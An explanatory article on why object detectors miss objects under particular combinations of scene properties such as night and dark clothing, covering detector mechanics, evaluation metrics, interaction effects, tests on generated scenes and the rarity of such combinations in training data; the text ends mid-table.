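# Why object detectors fail on particular combinations of scene properties, and how to test for it

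## What a detector does, and what it means to fail on a combination

Object detection is the task of locating every object of certain kinds in an image and naming its kind. An object detector is a program that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems act on such lists, and if an object is missing from the list, the software that uses it has no record of that object. Modern detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's boxes match the boxes that people have drawn on a large set of training images, rather than by writing rules for recognising a car.

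Testers commonly check how well a detector finds objects that are in darkness, far away, or partly hidden. A detector can pass each of these checks and still miss a distant, dark car half hidden behind a van. The way a detector turns pixels into boxes helps explain why.

### From pixels to boxes

An example input is a 1,000 by 600 pixel photograph of a street at dusk, with a pedestrian at the kerb. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that is now old, but it gives numerical settings for nearly every step.

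The detector first extracts features. Layers of small filters slide over the image and turn it into a coarser grid of about 60 by 40 cells, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that summarise the patch of street around it.

Next, the detector generates candidate boxes. At every cell it places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 20,000 in the whole image. A small network gives each anchor a score for whether it contains any object, and four corrections that shift and resize the anchor to fit. Suppose an anchor 90 pixels wide sits a little to the left of the pedestrian. The network expresses horizontal shifts as fractions of the anchor's width, so a correction of 0.1 moves the centre 9 pixels to the right. Width corrections are on a logarithmic scale, so a correction of −0.22 narrows the box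 to about 72 pixels. Many of the corrected boxes overlap almost completely. The detector drops those that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box, which leaves about 2,000, and the next step needs only the best 300.

The network scores each of these 300 candidates for every class it knows and for "background", and refines the box once more. The detector then discards boxes whose class scores are all below a set threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same pedestrian, so the detector removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. NMS occasionally deletes a correct box, for instance when two people stand close together. The detector outputs the boxes that are left.

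Other designs leave out some of these steps. One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes YOLO, the best known of them, as a single regression from image pixels to boxes and class probabilities. DETR-family detectors, which use transformers, learn to give one prediction per object and need neither anchors nor NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, though the new model it presents does not.

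Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects in COCO, a standard benchmark of photographs with 80 object classes, to the step in the detector that had failed. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of some 36,000 objects, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, missed 32.7%. Both detectors are several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the causes of the misses are still instructive. Errors in the class scores accounted for 77.5% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet. In most cases the detector had put a box around the object and then classified its contents as background.

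### When a box counts as correct

Before a test, annotators draw a true box around each object. The evaluator compares the predicted box with the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is therefore 0.6. A prediction usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so this box passes.

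If the box moves another 5 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.45. The evaluator then records both a miss, because the pedestrian has no correct box, and a false detection, because the predicted box matches no object. The same sideways error lowers the IoU more for distant objects, which appear smaller. An error of 4 pixels leaves the near pedestrian with an IoU of 0.82 but reduces the IoU to 0.43 for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) explains that each object can match only one prediction and that extra boxes count as false detections.

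The standard summary score is mean average precision (mAP). Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, lay out the calculation. The evaluator collects all predictions of one class from all test images, sorts them by confidence and works down the list. At each point two ratios describe the predictions so far:

- precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)
- recall = correct detections / all objects of the class that are really there

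Precision usually falls as recall rises, because the detector must accept less confident boxes to find more objects. The average precision for a class is the area under its precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes. For COCO, mAP is usually also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On that scale, the YOLO26 models of Jocher and colleagues score from 40.9 to 57.5, depending on their size.

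The miss rate is one minus the recall at the confidence threshold the detector uses in practice. It is simpler than mAP and better suited to studying combinations. Bolya and colleagues object that mAP combines different kinds of error, so a drop in the score could come from misplaced boxes, wrong classes or missed objects. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for automated driving, adds that the usual scores ignore how fast an object is moving. The mAP formula also has no term for lighting, clothing or distance.

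### Scene properties, values and combinations

A scene property is anything about a scene that can vary and be described in words, such as the lighting, the colour of a pedestrian's clothing, the distance or the degree of occlusion. Testers give each property a few discrete values, such as day, dusk and night for lighting, or near, middle and far for distance. A combination is a set of values of two or more properties that occur together in one scene. "Night, dark clothing" is a two-way, or pairwise, combination, and "night, dark clothing, far" is a three-way combination. The general term is "t-way", where t is the number of properties.

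Even ten properties with three values each allow 405 pairs of values, 3,240 triples and 59,049 complete scenes. Covering arrays are of interest because they reduce the number of scenes to test. They are compact tables of tests in which every pair or every triple of values appears at least once.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the US standards agency, gives the example of a fatal crash involving a car in autonomous mode. The crash followed what NIST describes as a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height, and its angle to the car. White trucks and bright skies are each common. Finding out whether all four factors were necessary would take more than one accident, because someone would have to change them one at a time.

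Showing a systematic error would also take more than one image, because any detector occasionally misses an object for no identifiable reason. A systematic error is a failure that persists across many images that share a combination of properties. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) therefore generated nine synthetic images of every scene, fixing the chosen properties and letting everything else vary, and scored the detector on its median result.

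### Interaction

Some combinations are hard only because each of their values is hard. Others are much harder than the separate effects of their values would predict, and this extra error is called the interaction. The table gives invented figures for a pedestrian detector on 10,000 test images, each containing one pedestrian.

| Lighting and clothing (invented data) | Share of images | Miss rate | Misses |
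|---|---|---|---|
| Day, bright | 70% | 4% | 280 of 7,000 |
| Day, dark | 20% | 6% | 120 of 2,000 |
| Night, bright | 8% | 7% | 56 of 800 |
| Night, dark | 2% | 38% | 76 of 200 |

By day, dark clothing adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate. For bright clothing, night adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the detector would miss 4 + 2 + 3 = 9% of pedestrians in dark clothing at night. It misses 38%, so the interaction is 29 points. As a formula, with *m* for the miss rate:

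interaction = *m*(night, dark) − *m*(night, bright) − *m*(day, dark) + *m*(day, bright)

Two effects can also be combined by multiplying detection rates or miss rates instead of adding. Dark clothing lowers the detection rate from 96% to 94%, and night lowers it from 96% to 93%. If each reduced detections by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the detection rate with both would be 0.94 × 0.93 / 0.96, or about 91.1%, which leaves a miss rate of about 8.9%. In terms of misses, dark clothing raises the rate by a factor of 1.5 and night by 1.75, and multiplying 4% by both factors predicts a miss rate of 10.5%. The observed 38% is far above these two predictions and the additive one, so the interaction exists on all three scales. Its size depends on the scale, and the observed miss rate is 29 points above the additive prediction and 3.6 times the prediction from multiplying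 miss rates.

With less extreme numbers, the choice of scale can decide whether there is an interaction. If the detector had missed 10.5% of the pedestrians in dark clothing at night, there would be an interaction of 1.5 points by addition and none by multiplication of miss rates. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) covers this problem, which is an old one in epidemiology. In the lung cancer data it uses, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint risk is about 3 points higher than addition predicts but only 0.78 times what multiplying the risk ratios predicts, so the interaction is positive on the first scale and negative on the second. VanderWeele and Knol note that whenever both factors have some effect, an interaction must appear on at least one of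 these scales. To say that two properties "interact" therefore means little unless the scale is given. They favour always reporting the additive measure because it counts extra cases, and the same reasoning suits a tester who cares how many pedestrians the detector misses.

A detector reports only objects that score above a threshold, and this can create an interaction in the misses that is absent from the scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian in bright clothing gets a class score of 0.80 by day, that dark clothing lowers the score by 0.25, and that night lowers it by 0.30. The pedestrian in dark clothing then scores 0.55 by day and 0.25 at night. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector misses only the pedestrian in dark clothing at night. The count of misses shows a pure interaction, although the two effects simply add in the scores. A tester who keeps the raw scores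 can tell this case from one in which the scores themselves show an interaction.

### How an average hides a bad combination

Over all 10,000 images in the table, the detector misses 532 pedestrians, or 5.3%. This is close to the 4% for the easiest condition because 70% of the images come from that condition. If the miss rate for dark clothing at night had been the 9% that addition predicts, the overall rate would have been 4.7%. A fourfold rise in the miss rate for one group of pedestrians therefore moves the overall rate by about half a point, which is no more than a developer might expect from a routine change in training.

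Breaking the results down by one property at a time helps only a little. The detector misses 13.2% of pedestrians at night and 8.9% of those in dark clothing. Both rates would cause some concern, but they are far below the 38% for dark clothing at night. The failure is even harder to recognize in a smaller test set. Among 500 images, about ten would show dark clothing at night, and a tester could easily attribute about four misses in those ten to bad luck. The overall miss rate also applies only to this mix of images. For a vehicle that works at night, where half the pedestrians wear dark clothes, the same detector would miss 22.5% of pedestrians.

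Real models show the same pattern. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested an image classifier, which labels a whole picture and draws no boxes, on 202,599 celebrity portraits. The classifier had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it was right 94.44% of the time. But it was wrong on 69% of the 2,947 portraits labelled in the data set as women wearing hats. By these figures, 1.5% of the images accounted for about 18% of the errors.

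### Failures of other kinds

A high error rate on a combination of properties may come largely from one of them. In the portrait test, the error rate was 44% across almost 9,800 men and women who wore hats and were not bald. Gannamaneni and colleagues think that the classifier probably took the hat for the main object and answered "artifact". Much of the error on women in hats therefore comes from the hat alone, although their error rate is higher still. Methods that search for weak subsets of the data usually compare a subset's error with the overall average, which cannot separate the effect of the hat from the effect of the combination. Separating them requires comparing women in hats with men in hats and with women without hats.

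Failures on combinations of scene properties differ from those caused by adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes computed to cause an error and often too slight for a person to notice. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to such perturbations separately from sensitivity to shifts in the data. A failure on a combination can occur without an attacker, and a tester can describe it in words and look for it in new images. It can still be limited to a narrow range of conditions. In the synthetic street scenes of *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), minor changes to a car's pose and size were enough to restore a correct detection, so a coarse value such as "far" may include both distances at which the detector works and distances at which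 it fails.

The definition also excludes objects of an unknown class. A detector whose classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian has no correct label for a horse. As Miller and colleagues explain, the detector is supposed to ignore anything outside its classes as background. Ignoring a horse may be dangerous on a road, but the remedy is to add a class. The pedestrian in dark clothing, however, belongs to a class that the detector knows and finds reliably under other conditions.

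Such a miss has two candidate causes. The first is the data. The training images may contain the combination too rarely for the network to learn it, or not at all. Miller and colleagues suspect this is why their detectors confused household objects seen from unusual angles. The second is the architecture. The way a detector builds, trains and filters its boxes may hinder detection of certain combinations however many examples there are. Similarly, in a training scheme that Jocher and colleagues set out to correct, the smallest objects can fall between the cells of the grid and contribute nothing to learning.

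## Combinations on which tested detectors have failed

Street photographs seldom allow a fair comparison between combinations. To learn whether a car's colour matters when another car half hides it, a tester would need two images of the same scene that differ only in that car's colour. Boreiko and colleagues generated such images instead, using their method BEV2EGO, which turns a bird's-eye view of a street into the view from a vehicle.

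### How BEV2EGO composes a scene

A scene starts as a map of a crossroads, with a camera at a fixed point. The program picks one of five car types and one of eleven colours at random, turns the car to an angle between −90° and 90°, and puts it somewhere on the road. It places a second car close by, pointing roughly the same or the opposite way, so that one car can hide part of the other.

*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* describes SCROD, the same team's earlier pipeline, which produces the pictures of the cars. SCROD cuts a car out of a real side-view photograph. An image generator repaints the car from its edges and a phrase such as "new green sports car", and another model redraws it from the chosen angle. SCROD can show only one car, in the middle of the picture. BEV2EGO uses the geometry of a pinhole camera to calculate the position and size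 of each of several cars. It also corrects their angles, because a car off to one side appears at a different angle from a car straight ahead facing the same way.

A generator then paints everything around the cars, following the road on the map and one of six descriptions, such as "in forest" or "on snowy street". The program may also reduce the resolution by a factor of up to four to imitate a weaker sensor. Boreiko and colleagues compared four generators on 120 scenes and found that a standard inpainting model often extended a car into a bigger vehicle, so the true box no longer fitted it. Another generator, which ignored the map, sometimes painted trees or sea under the cars. They chose a blend of two models that kept the cars largely intact and the road in place.

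### Scoring 1,200 scenes

The main test consists of 1,200 two-car scenes. Each scene has nine images, which help distinguish a systematic error from a chance error in one image.

Boreiko and colleagues score a detector by the Mean Median Score (MMS). For each image, they take all boxes that overlap the car's true box by at least a given IoU and note the highest probability of "car" that the detector gives to any of them. They take the median of these nine numbers and subtract it from 1. They can do this at a single IoU threshold or average the result over several. As a formula:

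MMS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − medianⱼ (maxₖ *p*ᵢⱼₖ)]

Here *p*ᵢⱼₖ is the probability of "car" for box *k* in image *j*, counting only boxes that reach the *i*-th of *n* IoU thresholds. Suppose a detector gives a car a probability of 0.9 in four images and 0.1 in the other five. The median is 0.1 and the score is 0.9, or 90 on the percentage scale of the published tables. If the probability in one of those five images rises to 0.9, the median becomes 0.9 and the score falls to 10. A scene therefore gets a very high score only if the detector does badly on at least five of its nine images.

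The table gives the results for five detectors. A lower MMS is better.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | MMS at IoU 0.5 | MMS averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (updated version) | 46.7 | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |

These detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, but their ranking is still of interest. YOLOv5x6 had the highest mAP on COCO, more than 7 points above Faster R-CNN, yet it did much worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. With three cars in each scene, YOLOv5x6 scored 31.7 and Faster R-CNN 16.1 (lower is better). Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testers should look at a detector's weakest subgroups as well as its average.

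The reversal may come partly from how MMS is calculated. MMS depends on the size of a detector's confidence scores, whereas average precision depends only on their order. A detector that gives every car a probability of 0.6 has an MMS of 40, even though it misses none of them at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Of the ten models Boreiko and colleagues tested, the five from the YOLO family all scored 31.5 or worse at IoU 0.5, while the other five all scored 17.9 or better. This split could arise because YOLO models generally give lower probabilities, or because they are actually worse at detection.

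The SCROD test results are consistent with this. The tests used single cars, mostly against plain backgrounds, and counted wrong answers instead of averaging probabilities. YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7%, and Faster R-CNN had an average error rate of 27%. So which of the two detectors is worse on unusual scenes depends on the scenes and on the score used.

### Errors that a single change removed

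In one scene beside a lake, a green SUV partly hid a black sports car, and Faster R-CNN classified the sports car as a boat. The lake may have contributed to the error. YOLOv5x6 recognised the sports car. Faster R-CNN also recognised it when Boreiko and colleagues reduced the occlusion slightly, and recognised it with high confidence when they changed the sports car's colour instead.

YOLOv5x6 classified a half-hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat, while RT-DETR-l correctly identified it as a car. YOLOv5n gave a blue coupe behind a red sports car a 32% probability of being a car, and slightly more occlusion reduced this to 0%. In other scenes, repainting a pink car red, repainting a white car grey, and doubling the resolution from 128 to 256 pixels each restored a correct detection.

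The sports car by the lake meets the definition of an interaction. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the result is 1 for the black car with more occlusion and 0 for both the black car with less occlusion and the repainted car with more occlusion. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 plus the result for a repainted car with less occlusion, so it is at least 1 whatever that last result is. Neither the colour nor the occlusion was enough to cause the error alone. As in the earlier example of the score threshold, the two effects may still be additive in the class scores. The example images come from scenes that Boreiko and colleagues selected because a detector had failed on them, so they don't show how common such errors are.

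Their breakdown by colour and car type covers all the scenes and allows a broader calculation. For Faster R-CNN, the MMS at IoU 0.5 was:

| | Coupe | Sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Black | 6.5 | 26.0 |

Black paint adds 0.8 points for a coupe and 18.4 for a sports car, an interaction of 17.6 points. The interaction averages 8.6 points across all ten models. No colour was the worst for every car type. White was the hardest sedan colour for Faster R-CNN, at 28.2, but white coupes scored 8.1.

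These averages are noisy because the 1,200 scenes are spread over 55 pairs of type and colour. That leaves a few dozen cars per pair, and distance, occlusion and background vary at random among them. The largest of 55 such averages will look striking even if the true values are all alike. Black sports cars had the worst average across the ten models, but all ten were tested on the same images, so a flaw in how the generator drew black sports cars could have affected every model's result.

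A detector can also score very badly on a combination without any interaction between the properties. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 image classifiers on rendered objects that they rotated, shrank, or both. Accuracy with both changes was 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points lower than for upright objects of normal size. For most networks, however, multiplying the success rates for the two separate changes predicted the result well. If a network correctly classifies 70% of rotated objects and 60% of shrunken ones, this rule predicts 42% for objects that are both. A tester who saw only the 42% might suspect a weakness specific to the combination, even though the two separate weaknesses are enough to explain the score.

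### Generated images and real ones

A detector may fail on a generated car because the car looks wrong. One way to check is to show the same images to several detectors. In the SCROD tests, Faster R-CNN mistook a small sports car at an angle of −50° against a grey background for an airplane in every image, while YOLOv5x6 made no errors on them. FCOS, a one-stage detector, mistook a purple SUV on a foggy beach for a bus in all 16 versions of the scene, but Faster R-CNN was right every time. With the SUV enlarged, FCOS recognised it in 13 of 16 images. FCOS also mistook a purple coupe for a suitcase in all 16 images at −80° but recognised it in all 16 at −70°.

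The pictures evidently contained enough information to recognise these cars. That is less certain for a black sports car turned by 90° against a blue background, which all five detectors got wrong in 83% to 98% of cases. Their most frequent wrong answers included a kite, a computer mouse and a giraffe. Even where only one detector fails, the cause could be a trace of the generator that doesn't affect the others.

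Boreiko and colleagues also compared their generated scenes with images of real cars. They cut two cars out of photographs, pasted them onto six backgrounds and moved one in front of the other to make 600 images with different degrees of occlusion. For five detectors, the scores on these images and on generated side views had an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. With all ten models, the correlation was 0.66, which they still regard as a sign that the findings carry over to images of real cars.

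The comparison varied only the occlusion, and only for cars seen from the side, so it does not test whether the effects of colour, angle or car type carry over to real images. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the errors. Five detectors can rank in the same order on two sets of images even if their miss rates are three times as high on one set as on the other. The "real" images were also collages that placed cars from one photograph into another, where the lighting could differ.

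Evidence from aerial images is more direct, but it concerns single properties. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 overhead views to test three types of vehicle detector, each trained on three real data sets. The detectors' weakest scene types in the generated images, above all urban and industrial areas, closely matched those in real images. The generated images covered 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather, with about 18 images for each. But Panev and colleagues grouped the images by only one property at a time, so their averages would hide a weakness limited to, say, industrial areas in snow.

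### Pedestrians in real photographs

Real photographs avoid the problem of generated cars, but the tester has to take the combinations that occur. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined 21 properties with six networks, using a large rendered data set and a smaller set of real street photographs, CityPersons. They called a property limiting if detection got worse as the property changed and the number of examples in the data did not explain the decline. Nine properties qualified:

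- occlusion, which had the strongest effect
- distance and the height of the pedestrian's box
- crowding by other pedestrians
- the strength of edges in the whole image, in the background and along the pedestrian's outline
- fog and wet streets

Bayzidi and colleagues did not measure combinations. They note that one photograph can contain several limiting properties at once, with no way to tell how much each contributed to a miss. For instance, distance and box height nearly always change together. But one item on the list, weak edges along a pedestrian's outline, is itself a combination. In their example, someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building. Neither the jacket nor the building produces a weak outline alone. The brightness of the whole image did not qualify as limiting.

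Published figures on lighting and demographic groups are detailed enough to calculate interactions. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs from four data sets. They labelled the pedestrians by age and gender, and one data set already had labels for skin tone. They included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. The table shows miss rates averaged over the eight detectors and the additive interaction calculated from them.

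| Groups compared | Miss rates by day | Miss rates at night | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults / children | 18.8% / 41.3% | 37.7% / 63.2% | +3.0 points |
| Men / women | 17.2% / 17.3% | 33.2% / 36.6% | +3.3 points |
| Light skin / dark skin | 27.3% / 27.2% | 47.2% / 44.0% | −3.0 points |

Children at night had by far the highest miss rate, but the separate effects of age and darkness account for most of it. Adding those effects predicts a miss rate of 60.2%, and the observed rate was 63.2%. Whether the observed rate is higher or lower than predicted depends on the scale used. Multiplying detection rates predicts a miss rate of about 55%, which is below the observed rate, while multiplying miss rates predicts about 83%, which is well above it.

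The average also combines two different patterns. For the four general-purpose detectors, the gap between children and adults was 6 to 14 percentage points wider at night. For three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors, it was narrower at night, perhaps because these detectors already missed 63% to 73% of adults then, which left little room for a higher miss rate on children.

The published percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children were in night images. With a sample that small, chance alone can move a detector's miss rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction, which is more than most of the interactions. Li and colleagues also point out that children have smaller boxes, so the "child, night" result may largely reflect the difficulty of detecting small boxes at night.

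The result for women is smaller but better supported. By day, the detectors missed men and women about equally often, so all three ways of combining the effects predict almost the same miss rate for women at night, between 33.2% and 33.4%. The observed rate was higher, at 36.6%. The EuroCity photographs come from one collection and include more than 1,200 men and 1,300 women at night. In that collection, one of the eight detectors showed a significant difference between men and women by day, while seven missed women significantly more often than men at night. The cause is unclear, since men and women in these photographs may also differ in clothing, height or distance from the camera.

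Li and colleagues did not find that dark skin at night was a particularly difficult combination for detectors. On average, the detectors missed slightly more light-skinned than dark-skinned pedestrians at night, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gannamaneni and colleagues searched for weak groups in BDD100k, the data set from which Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels. For a Faster R-CNN detector, the descriptions of the weakest groups repeatedly included occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but both can be true because Li and colleagues left out heavily occluded pedestrians. As with the women in hats, a single value, here occlusion, may also account for much of a group's high error rate.

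### Newer detectors

Recent tests include newer models but seldom test combinations of properties. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of the 2025 model YOLOv12 on 194,909 pedestrians in photographs from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed pedestrians who were seen from the side, stood with their legs together or had straight elbows. Missing pedestrians seen from the side is a serious weakness because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

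Khoshkdahan and colleagues also analysed occlusion separately for each of 17 joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate of ALFNet, one of the pedestrian detectors, was 28.7 points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden, but only 4.5 points higher for people whose left eye was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, the differences were 6.4 and 2.1 points. A single value such as "partly hidden" therefore covers cases of very different difficulty. The hidden ankle may not itself cause the misses, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the legs too.

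Open-vocabulary detectors take the name of the object to find as text instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested several of them by painting unusual objects into photographs of real streets. They used each of 179 scenes 20 times with different objects. In some scenes the detectors missed almost every object, while in most they missed none. Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's location matters more than what the object is. Locations differ in distance, lighting and road surface at the same time, and the study did not establish which property was responsible.

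The wording of the prompt also affects how many objects these detectors miss. Grounding DINO, which did best on the real objects, missed 25 of 179 when the prompt was "object" and 79 when it was "something on the street". For the painted objects, the same change raised the misses from 582 to 1,921 out of 3,539. A test of such a detector has to keep the prompt fixed or vary it like any other property.

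### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck in Florida, and the car's driver died. NIST attributes the crash to four factors: the truck's white color, the bright sky, the truck's height, and its angle. NIST cites a Tesla blog post and a press release from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash.

The agency's investigation supports a simpler explanation, that the truck's angle accounts for the failure. It found that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. If so, the system would probably have failed to react to a dark truck under a grey sky as well, and the colour and the sky would have contributed little or nothing. In the interaction formula, the miss rate for crossing trucks would then be high under every sky, and the interaction would be close to zero.

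If the failure occurred only when all four factors were present, engineers should collect images of white trucks against bright skies. If the system could not handle crossing vehicles at all, they would have to add that ability or prevent drivers from using the system on roads with cross traffic. A test could distinguish these two explanations by showing the system crossing trucks of several colours and heights under several skies, and the same trucks from behind.

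## Combinations that are rare or absent in training

A training set with thousands of night scenes, thousands of dark coats and thousands of distant pedestrians may still contain very few distant pedestrians in dark coats at night. If the properties vary independently, the expected number of images with a given combination is the size of the data set, *N*, multiplied by the share of each value:

expected count = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

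In an invented data set of 100,000 images with one pedestrian in each, 10% of the images show night, 25% dark clothing, 20% a distant pedestrian and 5% a mostly hidden one. If these properties occur independently, about 2,500 images show dark clothing at night. The pedestrian is also distant in about 500 of these, and mostly hidden as well in about 25 of those. If rain falls in 4% of the images, the expected number of images with all five properties is 1. The chance that the data set has no such image is roughly *e* to the power of minus the expected number, here 37%.

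The shortage is much worse for complete scenes than for pairs. Suppose scenes have ten independent properties, each with three values that occur in 80%, 15% and 5% of images. In a data set of 100,000 images, even the rarest value of a property occurs about 5,000 times, and the rarest pair of values about 250 times. But the ten properties can combine into 59,049 different complete scenes, and the data set contains on average only about 5,900 of them.

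Scene properties are seldom independent, and correlation can make a combination much more or less common than independence predicts. If 5% of 100,000 images show snow and 4% show a motorcycle, independence predicts 200 images with both. If riders avoid snow, so that only one in 1,000 snowy images shows a motorcycle, there are only 5 such images.

*FOCUS* (2021) describes about 21,000 images of ten kinds of object, labelled by time of day and weather. About 5% of the images labelled as day or night show night. If time of day were independent of class, 163 night images would be expected for a class with 3,049 images labelled as day or night, but there are 60. For another class with 1,111, 60 would be expected, but there are 180. Rain is rarer still, with between 2 and 92 images per class. The class with only 2 rainy images has 51 night images, so rain and night both occur, but if they were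 independent, the expected number of images of that object on a rainy night would be 0.06.

Driving data have similar gaps. *BDD100K* (2018) labels 100,000 driving images with six weather conditions, six scene types and three times of day, which makes 108 possible combinations. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) studies detectors on six pairs of scene type and time of day from this data set. All six pairs had the required 200 images and 1,000 vehicles. For people, the minimum was 200 images and 500 people in the test set, and only three pairs reached it: city streets by day, city streets at night and residential streets by day. The other three had enough images but too few people. If the training and test sets come from the same collection, a combination that is rare in training is usually rare in the test set too.

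### The weight of a rare combination in training

Engineers train a detector by lowering its average loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Grouped by combination, the average is:

average loss = Σ (share of the combination) × (mean loss on the combination)

Suppose a combination makes up 0.1% of the images, and the mean loss is 2.0 on it and 0.2 on everything else. The rare combination contributes 0.002 to an average of about 0.202. Learning to handle it perfectly would lower the average by 1%, and so would cutting the loss on all the other images by 1%. Networks learn from small batches of images, and with 16 images per batch, the rare combination appears about once in 62 batches.

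A small weight does not make failure inevitable. A large network can often fit both common and rare images, especially if what it learns from the common ones also applies to the rare ones. But it can also fit a handful of rare images by memorising them, without learning anything that helps with new ones.

The average also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. Engineers can raise the weight of a rare combination by drawing its images more often, as the 2026 detector study did by drawing its six pairs equally often in training. This adds no new images, so the network trains on the same few pedestrians more often.

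A combination that never appears in training contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss does not constrain how a network handles it. Two networks with the same training loss may give opposite answers on that combination, depending on how each extends what it learned from other combinations.

### Car models and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied this situation under controlled conditions in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, use the sliding filters described earlier. The networks in this study classify the object in an image and the direction from which the camera views it, but they do not perform object detection.

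The team built Biased-Cars, a data set of 15,000 realistic rendered street images of five car models. The viewing angle runs from 0° to 90° in five bins of 18°. Paint, lighting, background, clutter and occlusion also vary. The car models and angle bins form a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination.

Madan and colleagues held out five cells for testing, one in each row and one in each column, so every car model and every viewpoint lost exactly one combination. They trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20 cells, with the same number from each row and column. The training set always had 3,400 images, which gave 340 images per combination with 10 cells and 170 with 20. They chose this total by adding images until accuracy on the held-out cells stopped rising, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the results.

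The performance score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network that names 90% of the car models and 40% of the viewpoints correctly scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. As the number of training combinations grew, this score rose substantially on unseen combinations. It fell somewhat on new images of the training combinations, because the network had to learn more varied material from the same number of images. A developer who tests only on the training combinations would therefore tend to prefer the less varied training set, which does worse on unseen combinations.

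Madan and colleagues tested whether more training cells help only because some of them lie closer to the held-out viewpoints. They started with the cells closest to the held-out ones and added cells further and further away, and accuracy on the held-out cells still rose. They found the same pattern in photographs of toy vehicles and aircraft on a turntable, and in images of handwritten digits at different positions and sizes. The accuracies for the two separate tasks did not always rise steadily, which the team attributes to the random choice of cells.

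The experiment also compared a shared network with two separate networks, one trained to identify the car model and the other the viewpoint. The shared network used the same convolutional layers for both tasks and divided only at the end. It did as well or slightly better on the training combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen combinations with all five network designs tested. Networks that shared some layers came in between there, and accuracy fell gradually as they shared more layers.

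Madan and colleagues varied the width of the layers to check whether separate networks did better only because two networks have more neurons than one. A pair of narrow separate networks still beat a wide shared network with eight times as many neurons.

### Selective and invariant neurons

Madan and colleagues examined single neurons in the last convolutional layer to explain why separate networks did better. They averaged each neuron's activation over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The table gives invented values for one neuron, using a smaller grid.

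| Average activation | Front | Oblique | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Car B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
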